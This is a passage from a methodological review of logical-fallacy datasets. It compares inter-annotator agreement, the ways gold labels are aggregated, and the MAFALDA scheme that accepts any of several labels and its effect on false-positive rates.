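The table lists agreement figures for fallacy datasets. The literature summary by Helwe and colleagues is the source for the political debates, the ad hominem comments, the propaganda articles and the original figures for the Reddit corpus. For some of these figures, Helwe and colleagues do not specify whether agreement was measured before or after discussion. The figure for the Covid-19 dataset of Musi and colleagues comes from Glockner and colleagues, who cite it for comparison with their own.

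| Dataset | What annotators labelled | Types | Agreement | Before or after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | Segment with a scientist's comment | 10 | κ 0.47 | Before an expert set the final labels |
| Covid-19 | Social media posts and news | 10 | κ 0.52 | Not specified |
| Reddit corpus | Comment, checked for one type at a time | 8 | κ 0.515 (0.38 to 0.64 by type) | Not specified |
| Reddit corpus | Span of a given type | 8 | γ 0.60 to 0.80 by type | Not specified |
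| US presidential debates | Excerpt | 6 or 14, depending on the count | α 0.46 to 0.60, for a subset of fallacies | Not specified |
| Ad hominem | Reddit comment | 1 | κ 0.79 | Not specified |
| Propaganda | Span in a news article | 18 | γ 0.26, then 0.60 | Before, then after reconciliation |
| Missci | Faulty step from study to claim | 9 | α 0.520 | Individual labels, before merging |
| FAINA | Span in a Twitter post | 20 | γ 0.624, γ-cat 0.545 | After |
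| CoCoLoFa | Comment, relabelled by two linguists | 8 and "none" | κ 0.47 on average | Before |
| Reddit corpus | Comment, relabelled by the same linguists | 8 and "none" | κ 0.38 on average | Before |
| Templates for LOGIC | Structure of an argument of known type | 4 templates and "none fits" for each of 4 types | α 0.54 | After practice rounds |
| Emotional versions of LOGIC | Argument | 5 and "none" | κ 0.303 on average | Before |
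| LOGIC | Short example | 13 | None reported | – |
| LogicClimate | Span in a news article | 13 | None reported | – |

Most of the figures fall between 0.4 and 0.65. Researchers describe values in this range differently. Helwe and colleagues call 0.515 moderate, while Robbani and colleagues call 0.54 high. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, advised against drawing even tentative conclusions from data with an alpha below 0.667, and all the alphas in the table are below that level.

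Jin and colleagues report no agreement coefficient for either of their datasets. For LOGIC there was little to measure, because the labels came with the teaching material. The team used rules to merge different names for the same fallacy and asked annotators only about a few names that the rules couldn't resolve. Jin and colleagues describe no stage at which two people labelled the same example independently.

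LogicClimate had two annotators, so the team could have calculated a coefficient, but the paper reports only the result of an entrance test. Annotators classified 65 examples from LOGIC, five for each of 13 fallacy types, and scored above 85%. Random guessing would score about 7.7%, so 85% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.84 between an annotator and the answer key. That is higher than anything in the table, but every test item was a textbook example that contained a fallacy. Finding fallacies in a news article is a different task, and the test doesn't measure how often two annotators marked the same sentence.

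Helwe and colleagues cite the LOGIC paper as showing that agreement is harder to reach on individual words than on sentences, but the paper contains no agreement figure for either. Agreement on LOGIC and LogicClimate is therefore unknown, and there is no basis for calling it low.

### Where agreement stalls in FAINA

Ramponi and colleagues give the most detailed account of how agreement developed. Their two annotators labelled batches of 60, 120, 180, 360 and 720 posts, and the researchers measured agreement on each batch before and after the annotators discussed it. In the discussions, the annotators corrected slips but kept their different labels when each could defend their own.

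Over successive rounds, agreement before discussion moved closer to the level reached after discussion. The level after discussion barely changed, staying between 0.6 and 0.7 for gamma and between 0.5 and 0.6 for gamma-cat. Practice seems to have helped the annotators approach an upper limit on agreement but not raise it.

Part of that ceiling comes from the procedure, which let the annotators keep defensible differences. Requiring consensus would have produced higher figures from the same two people. The annotators also agreed less readily after the early rounds, which Ramponi and colleagues attribute to a growing understanding of the nuances. Fatigue could be another reason, because the last batch was as large as the other four combined.

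The figures by type show where the remaining disagreement lies. The table gives the highest and lowest values, along with two very common types.

| Fallacy type | Gamma-cat | Spans | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 0.71 | 482 | 16.1 |
| Slogan | 0.71 | 384 | 3.5 |
| Ad hominem | 0.67 | 319 | 16.0 |
| Slippery slope | 0.66 | 172 | 10.8 |
| Appeal to emotion | 0.47 | 2,049 | 5.1 |
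| Loaded language | 0.44 | 2,484 | 2.5 |
| Vagueness | 0.37 | 1,338 | 9.1 |
| Cherry picking | 0.34 | 94 | 28.8 |

What an annotator has to know explains the differences better than length does. Length doesn't fit, since slogans and loaded language are both short, and doubt is longer than vagueness. An annotator can recognise a slogan or an attack on someone's credibility from the post itself, but has to know what evidence the writer left out to recognise cherry picking. Vagueness, emotion and loaded language are matters of degree, and annotators draw the line in different places. These three types make up 53% of the spans in FAINA, so disagreements about degree affect much of the dataset.

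Ramponi and colleagues conclude that finding the spans is the main obstacle, because agreement drops only slightly, from 0.624 for location (gamma) to 0.545 for type (gamma-cat). However, the gap between these figures does not measure how much disagreement the types contribute, because gamma-cat covers only paired spans and has its own chance level. The counts for individual types support the conclusion more directly. One annotator marked 147 false analogies and the other 92, so even with the best possible pairing, at least 55 of the 147 would have no counterpart.

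### Why the figures do not form a ranking

The published figures in the table don't reliably rank the datasets because they measure different things. The ad hominem comments have the highest figure and the propaganda articles the lowest, but some of the differences in measurement are large enough to reverse that order.

For the propaganda articles, gamma rose from 0.26 to 0.60 after the annotators discussed and reconciled their labels, although the texts and the types were the same. FAINA's 0.624 is comparable to the 0.60 but not to the 0.26. A figure from after discussion is also weak evidence of how a new annotator, working alone, would label the same text.

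Annotators also received different amounts of help. Climate's annotators had the scientists' comments, Missci's had fact-checking articles, and Robbani and colleagues' specialists already knew the fallacy type. The effect is visible in the results for hasty generalization. Glockner and colleagues found it the most clear-cut type in Missci, probably because fact-checkers usually point out when a study has too few observations to support a claim. In CoCoLoFa, where the linguists had no such guidance, hasty generalization had the lowest agreement of any type, with a kappa of 0.21. When Yeh and colleagues had the same linguists relabel comments from the Reddit corpus, kappa for this type was −0.03, slightly worse than chance.

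The kappa of 0.79 for ad hominem comes from a simpler task, in which two groups of six workers looked for only one type of fallacy. If it compares the groups' joint verdicts, as Helwe and colleagues' summary suggests, it would be higher than the agreement between two individuals. Suppose each worker independently gives the more common answer to a yes-or-no question 80% of the time. Two workers would then agree on 68% of the comments, but the majority verdicts of two groups of five would agree on 89%. The workers had more trouble with sub-categories such as guilt by association, for which the summary mentions low agreement but gives no value.

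Researchers sometimes calculated agreement on only part of the data. Missci's alpha covers only the 253 of 435 faulty steps that at least two annotators found. The calculation also reduces each annotator's answer to a single label, although annotators could list interchangeable ones. Glockner and colleagues describe the resulting alpha of 0.520 as comparable to the kappas for Climate and Covid-19, and note that those datasets had two annotators instead of up to three. The restriction to 253 steps seems a more important difference, because it excludes every case in which only one annotator found a faulty step.

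Many of the gaps in the table are also too small to interpret. In the balanced example, with 100 texts and a kappa of 0.50, sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.33 to 0.67. Larger samples narrow that range, but a gap like the one between 0.47 and 0.52 could easily disappear in a new sample of texts.

### Agreement on "no fallacy"

To judge whether a false-positive rate is trustworthy, readers need to know how well annotators agree on which texts contain no fallacy. An agreement coefficient for the full set of labels does not show this, because it combines disagreements about whether a text contains a fallacy with disagreements about which type it contains. The table compares two imaginary pairs of annotators. Each annotator reads 100 texts and labels each one as "no fallacy" or as one of two fallacy types, which are roughly equally common.

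| | Ana and Ben | Carla and Dev |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose the same fallacy type | 35 | 35 |
| Both choose "no fallacy" | 40 | 40 |
| They choose different fallacy types | 0 | 25 |
| One chooses a fallacy, the other "no fallacy" | 25 | 0 |
| Kappa for the full labels | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Kappa for fallacy against no fallacy | 0.50 | 1.00 |

If a paper reported agreement only on the full labels, the two pairs would look nearly identical. Yet Carla and Dev agree completely about which texts belong in the negative class, while Ana and Ben disagree about a quarter of all the texts. A tester would therefore measure the same false-positive rate with Carla's labels as with Dev's, but could get very different rates with Ana's and Ben's.

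Few of the published figures separate the two kinds of disagreement. Alhindi and colleagues do not say whether "no fallacy" was among the labels when they calculated the kappa of 0.47 for Climate. The annotators of the Reddit corpus answered a yes-or-no question about one type of fallacy at a time, so a "no" meant only that the comment did not contain that type. For FAINA, gamma compares the spans that annotators marked and has no term for posts that both left unmarked. Missci contains no sound arguments, but Glockner and colleagues report a related measure. On 70 arguments that all three annotators had completed, each annotator found on average 72.5% of the faulty steps in the final version.

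The main exception is the relabelling exercise by Yeh and colleagues. They calculated a separate kappa for each label, including "none", by treating it as a yes-or-no question. The kappa for "none" therefore directly measures agreement on detection. Between the two linguists, it was 0.28 on CoCoLoFa, compared with 0.74 for appeals to worse problems and 0.68 for slippery slopes. Against the dataset's own labels, it was 0.40 for one linguist and 0.23 for the other. On the comments from the Reddit corpus, the linguists' kappa for "none" was 0.14.

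The linguists seemed unaware of how often they disagreed. On a five-point scale, they rated their confidence in their labels at 4.53 on average for CoCoLoFa and 4.57 for the Reddit comments, and they rarely felt they needed more context. One of them saw more fallacies than the other. For example, a commenter on abortion law argued that "the majority's voice should be the guiding light for lawmakers". Both linguists recognised an appeal to authority, but one considered it a legitimate way of explaining what democracy means.

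The drop from 0.28 to 0.14 could come entirely from the different compositions of the two samples, so it does not show that the Reddit comments were harder. Yeh and colleagues drew equal numbers of Reddit comments for each of the eight fallacy types and for "none", so only about 11% were labeled "none", compared with about 41% in CoCoLoFa as a whole. Suppose two annotators each judge correctly whether a text contains a fallacy 85% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Their kappa would be about 0.48 if 40% of the texts had no fallacy, but only 0.28 if 11% had none. The difference in composition would not explain the lower average across the fallacy types, since each type was more common in the Reddit sample than in CoCoLoFa.

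Even a kappa for detection does not measure how reliable the negative class is. In the two examples with annotators A and B, kappa was slightly lower when fallacies were rare (0.44) than when they were common (0.50), but agreement on the negative class was higher. Of the texts that at least one annotator cleared, both cleared 89% when fallacies were rare and 62% when they were common. Readers could calculate this agreement if researchers published the four counts behind their kappa: how many texts both annotators flagged, how many both cleared, and how many each flagged alone.

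## How differing judgements become one gold label

Aggregation turns several annotators' labels into one gold label, usually by a vote, a discussion or an expert's decision. Some datasets skip this step because the label comes from a quiz site or from an instruction given to the writer. All of these methods produce some wrong labels, but a wrong label affects the false-positive rate only if it moves a passage into or out of the negative class.

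### Majority vote

In a majority vote, several people label a passage independently, and the most common label becomes the gold label. This works well when mistakes are random. If three annotators each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 90% of the time.

That calculation assumes a right answer exists. Suppose instead that 60% of careful readers would call a passage fallacious and 40% would not. If three annotators were drawn at random from these readers, a majority would vote "fallacy" about 65% of the time, and two such panels would disagree about 46% of the time. With 101 annotators, the majority would vote "fallacy" about 98% of the time. The label would then be repeatable, but 40% of careful readers would still reject it.

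A single vote that covers both the fallacy types and "no fallacy" can also put a passage in the wrong class. If two of five annotators choose "no fallacy" and the other three choose ad hominem, strawman and red herring respectively, "no fallacy" has the most votes, and the passage joins the negative class even though most annotators found it fallacious. A team can avoid this by voting first on whether the passage is fallacious and then on the type, but in this example the second vote would end in a three-way tie.

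Spans are even harder to decide by majority vote. Ramponi and colleagues describe a post about an American study and a mutation that spreads four times faster. Their two annotators interpreted it differently and marked different spans, both plausible. Two annotators who disagree can't form a majority, and keeping only the words both marked could produce a span that neither chose.

### Discussion until the annotators agree

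Annotators can instead compare their labels and reasons until they agree on one label. If two of three annotators overlooked a word, the third can point it out, whereas a majority vote would have kept their mistake. Helwe and colleagues list several teams that reconciled their annotators' labels in some way, including the teams that built the Reddit corpus and Climate.

But a discussion can also end because one person is more confident or stubborn than the others, and the final label doesn't show whether that happened. Helwe and colleagues object to forcing agreement where several answers are defensible. If annotators settled on causal oversimplification for the argument about the New Hampshire primary, every checker that answered "false causality" would lose points for an equally plausible reading.

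Discussion also takes a lot of time. The MAFALDA team didn't have to agree on one label, but still spent 130 person-hours on 200 texts, or 39 minutes of work per text. At the same rate, the 7,706 comments in CoCoLoFa would take about 5,000 person-hours. Helwe and colleagues consider MAFALDA too small to train models and intend it only for testing.

### Decision by one expert

For Climate, Alhindi and colleagues had two annotators label each segment, and then an expert in argumentation and fallacy theory chose the final label. The expert reviewed the cases where the annotators agreed as well as those where they disagreed, and so could correct a mistake that both had made.

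The final labels still depend on the expert's own idea of a fallacy. A strict expert would label more segments fallacious throughout the dataset, which would shrink the negative class. The published kappa of 0.47 can't be used to detect this tendency, because it measures agreement between the first two annotators. To find out how much the labels depend on the expert, the team would need a second expert to label at least a sample.

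The two linguists who relabelled comments for CoCoLoFa both had doctorates and more than 20 years of professional experience, yet one consistently found more fallacies than the other. A dataset that used only that linguist's labels would have had a smaller negative class, possibly much smaller.

### Labels from quiz sites

People who write an example to teach one type of fallacy usually make it clear, so the examples that LOGIC took from teaching material probably include fewer borderline cases than text written for other purposes. Their labels also depend on how the compilers grouped the material.

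Hasty generalization, where Papadopulos and colleagues found slippery slopes, is not the only LOGIC class that mixes different fallacies. The false cause class includes post hoc arguments, which infer that one event caused another because it came first. The ad hominem class includes tu quoque, in which a speaker answers criticism by accusing the critic of the same fault.

Papadopulos and colleagues call these mixed groupings coherent and note that an appendix to the original LOGIC paper lists the sub-types, so the mixtures are not annotators' mistakes. They still cause problems for anyone who relies on the class names. When the researchers asked a language model to extract typical patterns from each class, it missed some sub-types, probably because the class name steered it towards the fallacy it associated with that name. They had to pick out frequent missing sub-types by hand and repeat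 the procedure.

A checker can lose points for the same reason. If it correctly labels an argument a slippery slope but the dataset labels it a hasty generalization, the answer counts as an error in classification, though not in detection.

Merging classes can remove such errors. Alhindi and colleagues combined the labels of five datasets into 28 types, one of which covers false cause, false causality and causal oversimplification. Both readings in the New Hampshire dispute then receive the same label, so they no longer count as a disagreement.

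However, merging names does not reconcile different definitions. Alhindi and colleagues note that "irrelevant authority" covers only false authorities in the Covid-19 dataset, but in the propaganda dataset it also covers valid authorities cited without supporting evidence. An appeal to a real expert could therefore be fallacious in one dataset and acceptable in the other.

### Labels fixed by an instruction

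The CoCoLoFa team set each label before the comment was written. In the first three rounds of collection, a worker had a 10% chance of being assigned each of the eight fallacy types and a 20% chance of being told to write without a fallacy. That instruction became the gold label. This method spares researchers a long search through ordinary comments for rare fallacies, but it works only if workers follow their instructions.

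Yeh and colleagues removed comments that were obviously off-topic, that a worker had pasted under several articles, or that repeated one word throughout. None of these criteria tests whether a comment contains the assigned fallacy. When the two linguists read 237 comments, they identified 12 as "fallacy-like" but valid, because the writers had used an argumentation scheme, such as an appeal to an expert, without misusing it.

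Yeh and colleagues considered an error rate of 12 in 237 comments, or 5%, acceptable for a method that scales. They thought having workers check every comment against Walton's critical questions would be too slow. The rate is higher among comments with a fallacy label, the only ones where this error can occur. About 59% of all CoCoLoFa comments have such a label, so a sample with the same mix would contain about 141 of them, and 12 is 8.5% of 141.

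The 12 comments are also only part of the disagreement. The higher of the linguists' two kappas with the dataset's "none" label is 0.40, and with this mix of comments, even that implies disagreement on roughly a quarter of the sample about whether a comment contains a fallacy.

Labelling a valid comment as a fallacy does not raise the false-positive rate. A checker that doesn't flag the comment gets a false negative, and one that flags it gets a true positive, so this error rewards over-flagging. The opposite error, in which a worker who was supposed to write a sound comment accidentally commits a fallacy, raises the false-positive rate when a checker flags the comment.

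The linguists sometimes found a different fallacy from the one the writer had intended. Yeh and colleagues ask whether the writer, the reader or someone else should decide in such cases. Using the instruction as the gold label lets the writer decide, which is an awkward standard for a checker meant to help readers, who see only the comment.

In Argotario, the other players' guesses partly check the assigned label, but they are hard to interpret because writers try to make their arguments look sound. If another player answers "no fallacy", the writer may have failed to write a fallacy or may have hidden it well.

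### Arguments written and checked by models

*Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human writers with language models. Its dataset, LoFa, contains 19,492 arguments for 1,952 false claims, such as the claim that oxygen is not the most abundant element in the Earth's crust. The researchers built it to test whether a language model will abandon a correct answer when someone argues against it, not to test fallacy checkers.

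For each claim, a program retrieved true facts from Wikipedia and a model invented false ones. Ten writer models then turned this material into arguments, each using a different assigned fallacy. Another model checked whether each argument matched its assigned type, and if it did not, the writer tried again. The final dataset is only 28 arguments short of ten per claim, so almost every assignment eventually produced an argument that passed.

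Shen and colleagues report that the checking model's answers were more than 95% consistent with those of a panel of five experts, but people did not check the whole dataset. The model had to choose the best fit from ten fallacy types, with no option for "none", so the 95% figure is little evidence of whether it can recognise an argument without a fallacy. An argument that contains two fallacies also gets only one label.

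Repeated attempts may also favour obvious examples, because an argument stays in the dataset only if the checking model correctly identifies its type. One published example of circular reasoning includes the sentence "This circular logic is flawless", so a fallacy checker could get the right answer from the word "circular" alone. Like LOGIC, LoFa has no negative class, so it can't provide a false-positive rate on its own.

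### When annotators look for one fallacy at a time

To build their corpus, Sahai and colleagues searched a year of Reddit comments for the names of fallacies and found about 105,000 matches. When a user replied to a comment by naming a fallacy, the researchers treated that comment as a candidate for that type. Crowd workers then read the candidate, the accusing reply and some of the surrounding discussion.

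Each batch of ten candidates covered one fallacy type. Workers marked the fallacious span if they found that type, and for most types they also answered a question to show they had understood it. For a false dilemma, for example, they had to name an option the comment had left out. These questions make a careless "yes" less likely, but they don't help identify fallacies of other types.

Suppose a comment says that vegans are too stupid to understand biology, and someone accuses it of appealing to nature. A worker who looks for an appeal to nature will correctly answer "no", and the comment will enter the negative class despite its personal attack. If a checker flags the attack, that counts as a false positive. Workers on this project would not have caught the attack in another batch either, because Sahai and colleagues left out the fallacies that an earlier Reddit dataset had covered, and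 ad hominem is not among their eight types.

Sahai and colleagues recognised that a comment could contain a different fallacy from the one it was accused of. They found no such case in a large sample of comments they reviewed, and concluded that such cases should be rare.

A short list of types can cause the same problem even if annotators look for every type on it. Yeh and colleagues had one of their linguists label 500 comments from the *New York Times* website. The linguist found several fallacies outside CoCoLoFa's eight types, including ad hominem, so the researchers scored each checker twice, counting comments with only these other fallacies once as fallacious and once as non-fallacious. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, which received no examples, and for BERT, a much smaller language model they had trained on CoCoLoFa.

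| Checker | How other types count | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Fallacy | 52% | 75% | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | No fallacy | 21% | 84% | 0.34 |
| BERT | Fallacy | 45% | 65% | 0.53 |
| BERT | No fallacy | 18% | 64% | 0.28 |

For 31 of every 100 comments that GPT-4o flagged, whether the flag counted as correct depended only on this choice. The linguist's opinion of the comments was the same in both versions.

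### What relabelling found

Helwe and colleagues provide the best available check on older labels. To build MAFALDA, they drew 200 texts at random from three sources (124 from the Reddit corpus, 59 from the data of Jin and colleagues, and 17 from the presidential debates), removed the existing labels and relabelled the texts. The new labels matched the old ones in 143 texts (71.5%). A text counted as a match if at least one of its original fallacies was among the new labels, or if neither set of labels included a fallacy.

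Helwe and colleagues attribute the differences in the remaining 57 texts mainly to their new list of types, so these are not all mistakes. They added some types, such as appeal to ridicule, and dropped others that they considered too vague, such as intentional fallacy. They also divided some types more finely, so a text previously labelled "appeal to emotion" might now be labelled "appeal to fear". Two annotators could agree completely about such a text and still label it differently if they used different lists.

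Changes in whether a text is labelled fallacious at all matter more for a false-positive rate. Under the original labels, 71 of the 200 texts were non-fallacious, but after relabelling only 63 were. Helwe and colleagues explain that the crowd workers for the Reddit corpus had checked for only one type of fallacy. In these cases, a new label for another type need not contradict the old judgement.

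The drop from 71 to 63 non-fallacious texts is a net change. Some texts may have moved from fallacious to non-fallacious, in which case more than 8 moved the other way. Since only 57 texts changed in total, between 8 and 32 of the original 71 must have been relabelled as fallacious, or 11% to 45% of the old negative class in this sample.

Even the lower figure is hard to reconcile with the view of Sahai and colleagues that such cases should be rare. Part of the gap may come from differences in the texts. For MAFALDA, Helwe and colleagues joined each Reddit comment to the previous post where one was available, so some of the newly found fallacies may be in a post that the original workers were not judging. Another part may come from MAFALDA's list of fallacy types, which is more than twice as long as the original list of eight.

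The published totals do not show how many labels changed because the new annotators judged the same question differently. To find out, researchers could map the old labels onto the new list of types and compare only the comments that both groups judged, one type at a time. Any remaining differences would reflect judgement or error, not the choice of types.

To check annotation quality, Alhindi and colleagues had an expert review 70 passages from the propaganda dataset on which their best model had disagreed with the gold label, five for each of 14 types. The expert labelled each passage independently before comparing the result with the other two labels, and agreed with the gold label in 75% of cases, with the model in 15%, and with neither in 10%.

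One passage describes a lawyer as "even loonier" than her client. The gold label was doubt, meaning an attack on someone's credibility, and the model's label was name calling. The expert preferred doubt but considered name calling less relevant, not wrong. In another passage, a politician calls Christianity "Europe's last hope". The gold label was slogan, but the expert preferred the model's label, flag-waving.

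Alhindi and colleagues present this as an analysis of how annotation quality affects performance, but they do not measure the effect on the model's score. The model's accuracy on this dataset was 73%, and correcting the gold labels would raise it to about 77% if the expert's 15% applied to all the model's errors. But the sample gave rare types as much weight as common ones, and the expert did not review answers that matched the gold label. Some of those may also have been wrong, which would lower the corrected score. Every passage in the sample had a fallacy label, so the analysis gives no information about false positives.

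The expert's review led to a proposal for choosing among defensible labels. Annotators would look first for faults in an argument's structure, then for diversions and logical fallacies, and use labels such as loaded language only if nothing else fits. This rule would make gold labels more consistent, but the rejected labels would still be defensible.

### Arguments for and against a single label

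A single gold label makes scores comparable. If two teams test their checkers on the same passages but each uses the annotator it trusts most, the difference between their scores may come from the annotators rather than the checkers. A fixed label prevents this, even when the label is debatable.

Single labels are also convenient for training, since an ordinary classifier learns to predict one answer per passage. After training on CoCoLoFa, BERT detected fallacies with 83% precision and 89% recall. If those figures are for the fallacious class, its kappa with the dataset's labels was about 0.62, well above both linguists' values on their sample. BERT probably learned some of the habits of people who write fallacies on request, since a small model is unlikely to judge arguments better than the linguists do.

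It is unclear how much of that training carries over to other text. On the Reddit corpus, the same model had an F1 of 0.63, and a BERT model trained on Reddit comments had 0.68. Yeh and colleagues take the small gap between the models as evidence that training on CoCoLoFa generalises well, but a checker that flagged every comment would have an F1 of about 0.67, because about half of the Reddit corpus is fallacious.

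Another argument for aggregation is that it often removes mistakes, but a team can do this without reducing every passage to one label. The annotators in the VariErr study withdrew explanations they no longer accepted and kept the different labels they could still defend. Yeh and colleagues recommend something similar for future fallacy datasets, with clear instructions, several labels where necessary and a separate reason for each, though they suspect this would be costly on a large scale.

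The main argument against a single label is that it makes a contested passage look like a clear one. When annotators disagree only about the type of fallacy, a tester can limit the harm by merging similar types or scoring detection alone, but neither helps when they disagree about whether there is a fallacy at all. Nobody can reconstruct the individual judgements from the gold label alone. Teams that already have several people's labels could publish them with little extra work, and keep the gold label for anyone who wants a single answer.

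## Accepting any of several labels: the MAFALDA scheme

The MAFALDA team kept some of its disagreements in the gold standard. A checker gets full credit for giving any one of the labels the team accepted for a span. Helwe and colleagues call this disjunctive annotation, because the labels are alternatives linked by "or". Multi-label annotation requires every label, and the parallel annotation that Ramponi and colleagues use for FAINA keeps a separate gold standard for each annotator.

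### Gold standard and prediction

The scheme treats a text as a sequence of sentences and a span as any run of consecutive sentences. Let S be the set of all spans in a text, F the set of 23 fallacy types, and ⊥ a special label that means "no fallacy". The gold standard G for the text is a set of pairs (g, L), where g is a span and L is the set of labels that count as correct for it:

G ⊆ S × (𝒫(F ∪ {⊥}) \ {∅, {⊥}})

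The symbol 𝒫 stands for the power set, the collection of all subsets. The last part of the formula excludes the empty set and the set containing only ⊥, so every span in the gold standard has at least one fallacy type.

If a span's label set L is {appeal to ridicule, strawman}, either label is correct. If a span needs two labels, the gold standard lists it twice, with one set for each. If the set is {appeal to fear, ⊥}, a checker may label the span an appeal to fear or leave it unlabeled.

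A prediction P is a set of pairs (p, l), each with a span p and exactly one fallacy type l:

P ⊆ S × F

A checker can't predict ⊥. It indicates that a passage is sound by not flagging it. But it can give a span several types by listing the span more than once.

The scheme doesn't specify where the alternative labels come from. One annotator can suggest several, a group that fails to agree can keep more than one, or researchers can pool the labels of people who worked separately.

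### Precision and recall with alternatives

To compare a predicted span with a gold span, Helwe and colleagues multiply the overlap in text by a factor for the label:

C(p, l, g, L, h) = (|p ∩ g| / h) × δ(l, L)

Here |p ∩ g| is the length of the text that the two spans share, and δ(l, L) is 1 if the predicted type l is in the set L and 0 otherwise. For precision, h is the length of the predicted span, and for recall it is the length of the gold span, so dividing by h gives the overlap as a fraction of that span.

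Precision takes the best match for each prediction and averages the results:

Precision(P, G) = (1 / |P|) × Σ₍p, l₎ ∈ P max₍g, L₎ ∈ G C(p, l, g, L, |p|)

Recall takes the best match for each required gold span:

Recall(P, G) = (1 / |G⁻|) × Σ₍g, L₎ ∈ G⁻ max₍p, l₎ ∈ P C(p, l, g, L, |g|)

G⁻ is the gold standard without the optional spans, which are those with ⊥ among their labels. |P| and |G⁻| are numbers of pairs, while |p| and |g| are lengths of text.

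If a checker predicts nothing, precision is 1, because Helwe and colleagues think only false predictions should lower it. If the gold standard requires no predictions, recall is 1. If a checker flags something in a text without gold spans, the precision formula is undefined, but the paper's list of edge cases sets precision to 0.

In one of the paper's examples, one gold-standard span has the label appeal to fear and another has the set {ad populum, ad hominem}. A checker predicts ad hominem for a stretch of text that lies 70% in the first span and 30% in the second. The first span contributes 0.7 × 0 = 0 and the second contributes 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. Since this is the only prediction, precision is 0.3. The label is acceptable for the second span, but most of the flagged text lies outside that span.

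Recall also depends on the lengths of the gold spans. Suppose the checker flagged 100 characters, 30 of them in the second gold span, which is 60 characters long. That span scores 30/60 = 0.5 and the appeal to fear scores 0, so recall is 0.25.

Helwe and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a text of four sentences and letters in place of fallacy names. Suppose the sentences are equally long. Sentences 1 and 2 together form a span with the labels {appeal to ridicule, strawman}, and sentence 4 is a hasty generalization. A checker makes five predictions:

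| Sentence | Predicted type | Best match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Appeal to ridicule | 1 |
| 1 | Strawman | 1 |
| 2 | Hasty generalization | 0 |
| 3 | Ad hominem | 0 |
| 4 | Appeal to ridicule | 0 |

Precision is 2/5 = 0.4. For recall, the best prediction covers half of the first gold span, and no prediction has the right type for sentence 4, so the average is 0.25. F1 is about 0.31.

Helwe and colleagues prove that predicting extra acceptable labels for the same span can't raise recall, because only the best match counts. It can raise precision, however. The checker gave both acceptable labels for sentence 1. Without the strawman prediction, its precision would have been 1/4 = 0.25 instead of 0.4, although it would have found the same faulty passage. A checker that knows which types tend to overlap could therefore improve its precision by listing them together.

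The best-match rule replaces the sum used in an earlier scoring method for propaganda articles. The sum can produce impossible values when different types belong to one broader category. Helwe and colleagues give the example "You are a liar. Therefore you are wrong." The gold standard labels both sentences together as one abusive ad hominem. A checker labels the first sentence abusive ad hominem and the whole text tu quoque. Both types are credibility fallacies, so if a tester scores only the categories, adding the two overlaps gives a recall of 1.25 with the lengths in the paper, while the best match gives 1.

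The rule also favours checkers that mark a fallacy as a single span. If a checker splits a gold span into two predictions that cover 60% and 40% of it, the rule uses the best match, 0.6, rather than the sum, 1.

### The effect on false positives

Precision falls below 1 to the extent that predictions lack a match. Adding a label to a gold set can only improve a prediction's best match or leave it unchanged, so accepting alternative labels can remove false positives but never create them.

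Accepting any of several labels solves the problem that single labels cause when annotators disagree about the type of fallacy. In the argument about the New Hampshire primary, a checker can answer either "false causality" or "causal oversimplification" without losing points.

However, accepting alternative fallacy types doesn't correct the error when a checker misses a fallacy altogether. Singh and colleagues trained ModernBERT, a small language model, on CoCoLoFa and examined its errors on the dataset's fallacious comments. In 76.9% of these errors, the model answered "none". Accepting alternative types could have removed at most the other 23.1%, where the model chose the wrong type.

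The ⊥ label handles disagreement about whether there is a fallacy at all. Suppose a text's only gold span is the warning about disinfectants and Covid-19, with the labels {appeal to fear, ⊥}. The table compares scoring by type with scoring for detection, where every type becomes "fallacy".

| Checker's response | Precision by type | Precision for detection | Recall in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
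| Flags nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Calls the warning an appeal to fear | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Calls the warning a false dilemma | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flags a different sentence | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A checker makes no error by leaving this span unflagged or by flagging it with an accepted fallacy type. A flag of the wrong type is an error only when the scoring takes types into account. When only detection is scored, a flag on this span is never a false positive, whatever the checker's reason for flagging it.

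This treatment can favor eager checkers over cautious ones. Suppose a text has four required spans, four optional ones and several sound sentences, all of the same length. One checker flags the four required spans and four sound sentences, for a detection precision of 4/8 = 0.5. Another flags the same eight sentences and all four optional spans, for a precision of 8/12, or about 0.67. Both have a recall of 1. The second checker scores higher because its flags on the optional spans count as correct, while the first gets no credit for leaving those spans alone. Dropping those flags from the calculation would give both checkers a precision of 0.5.

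An optional label can also lower recall. If a text contains an optional appeal to fear and a required hasty generalization, a checker that finds only the appeal to fear has a recall of 0. If both spans were required, its recall would be 0.5.

The effect of a false positive on a text's score depends on what else is in the text. On a text without gold spans, any flag reduces precision to 0 and F1 from 1 to 0, whether the checker flagged one sentence or ten. In a text with one fallacy that the checker also found, one additional wrong flag lowers precision only to 0.5 and F1 to 0.67.

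Accepting alternative labels also doesn't help a checker that uses a different definition of a fallacy. Under the MAFALDA guidelines, a false claim such as "Paris is the capital of England" is not a fallacy, because it is not an argument, and an insult on its own is not a fallacy either. The guidelines also exempt a recommendation to wear a mask on public transport because you could otherwise get infected. This appeals to fear, but Helwe and colleagues consider the argument valid. Flagging any of these counts as a false positive unless the team recorded a disagreement about the passage.

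### How often MAFALDA has alternatives

The annotated part of MAFALDA has 200 texts, of which 63 contain no fallacy according to the team. The other 137 contain 203 different spans with a total of 268 labels. Helwe and colleagues published the number of labels per span in the first version of their paper:

| Labels on the span | Spans | Total labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 147 | 147 |
| 2 | 48 | 96 |
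| 3 | 7 | 21 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| All | 203 | 268 |

By this count, 56 spans (28%) have alternative labels. The later version of the paper says 65, but that is the number of extra labels (268 labels minus 203 spans).

Of the 268 labels, 14 are ⊥ and 254 are fallacy types. (The paper's introduction mentions 260 fallacies, which matches neither total.) Since ⊥ can appear only once in a set and only beside a fallacy type, 14 of the 56 spans with alternatives are optional. For the other 42, the alternatives the team recorded differ only in fallacy type.

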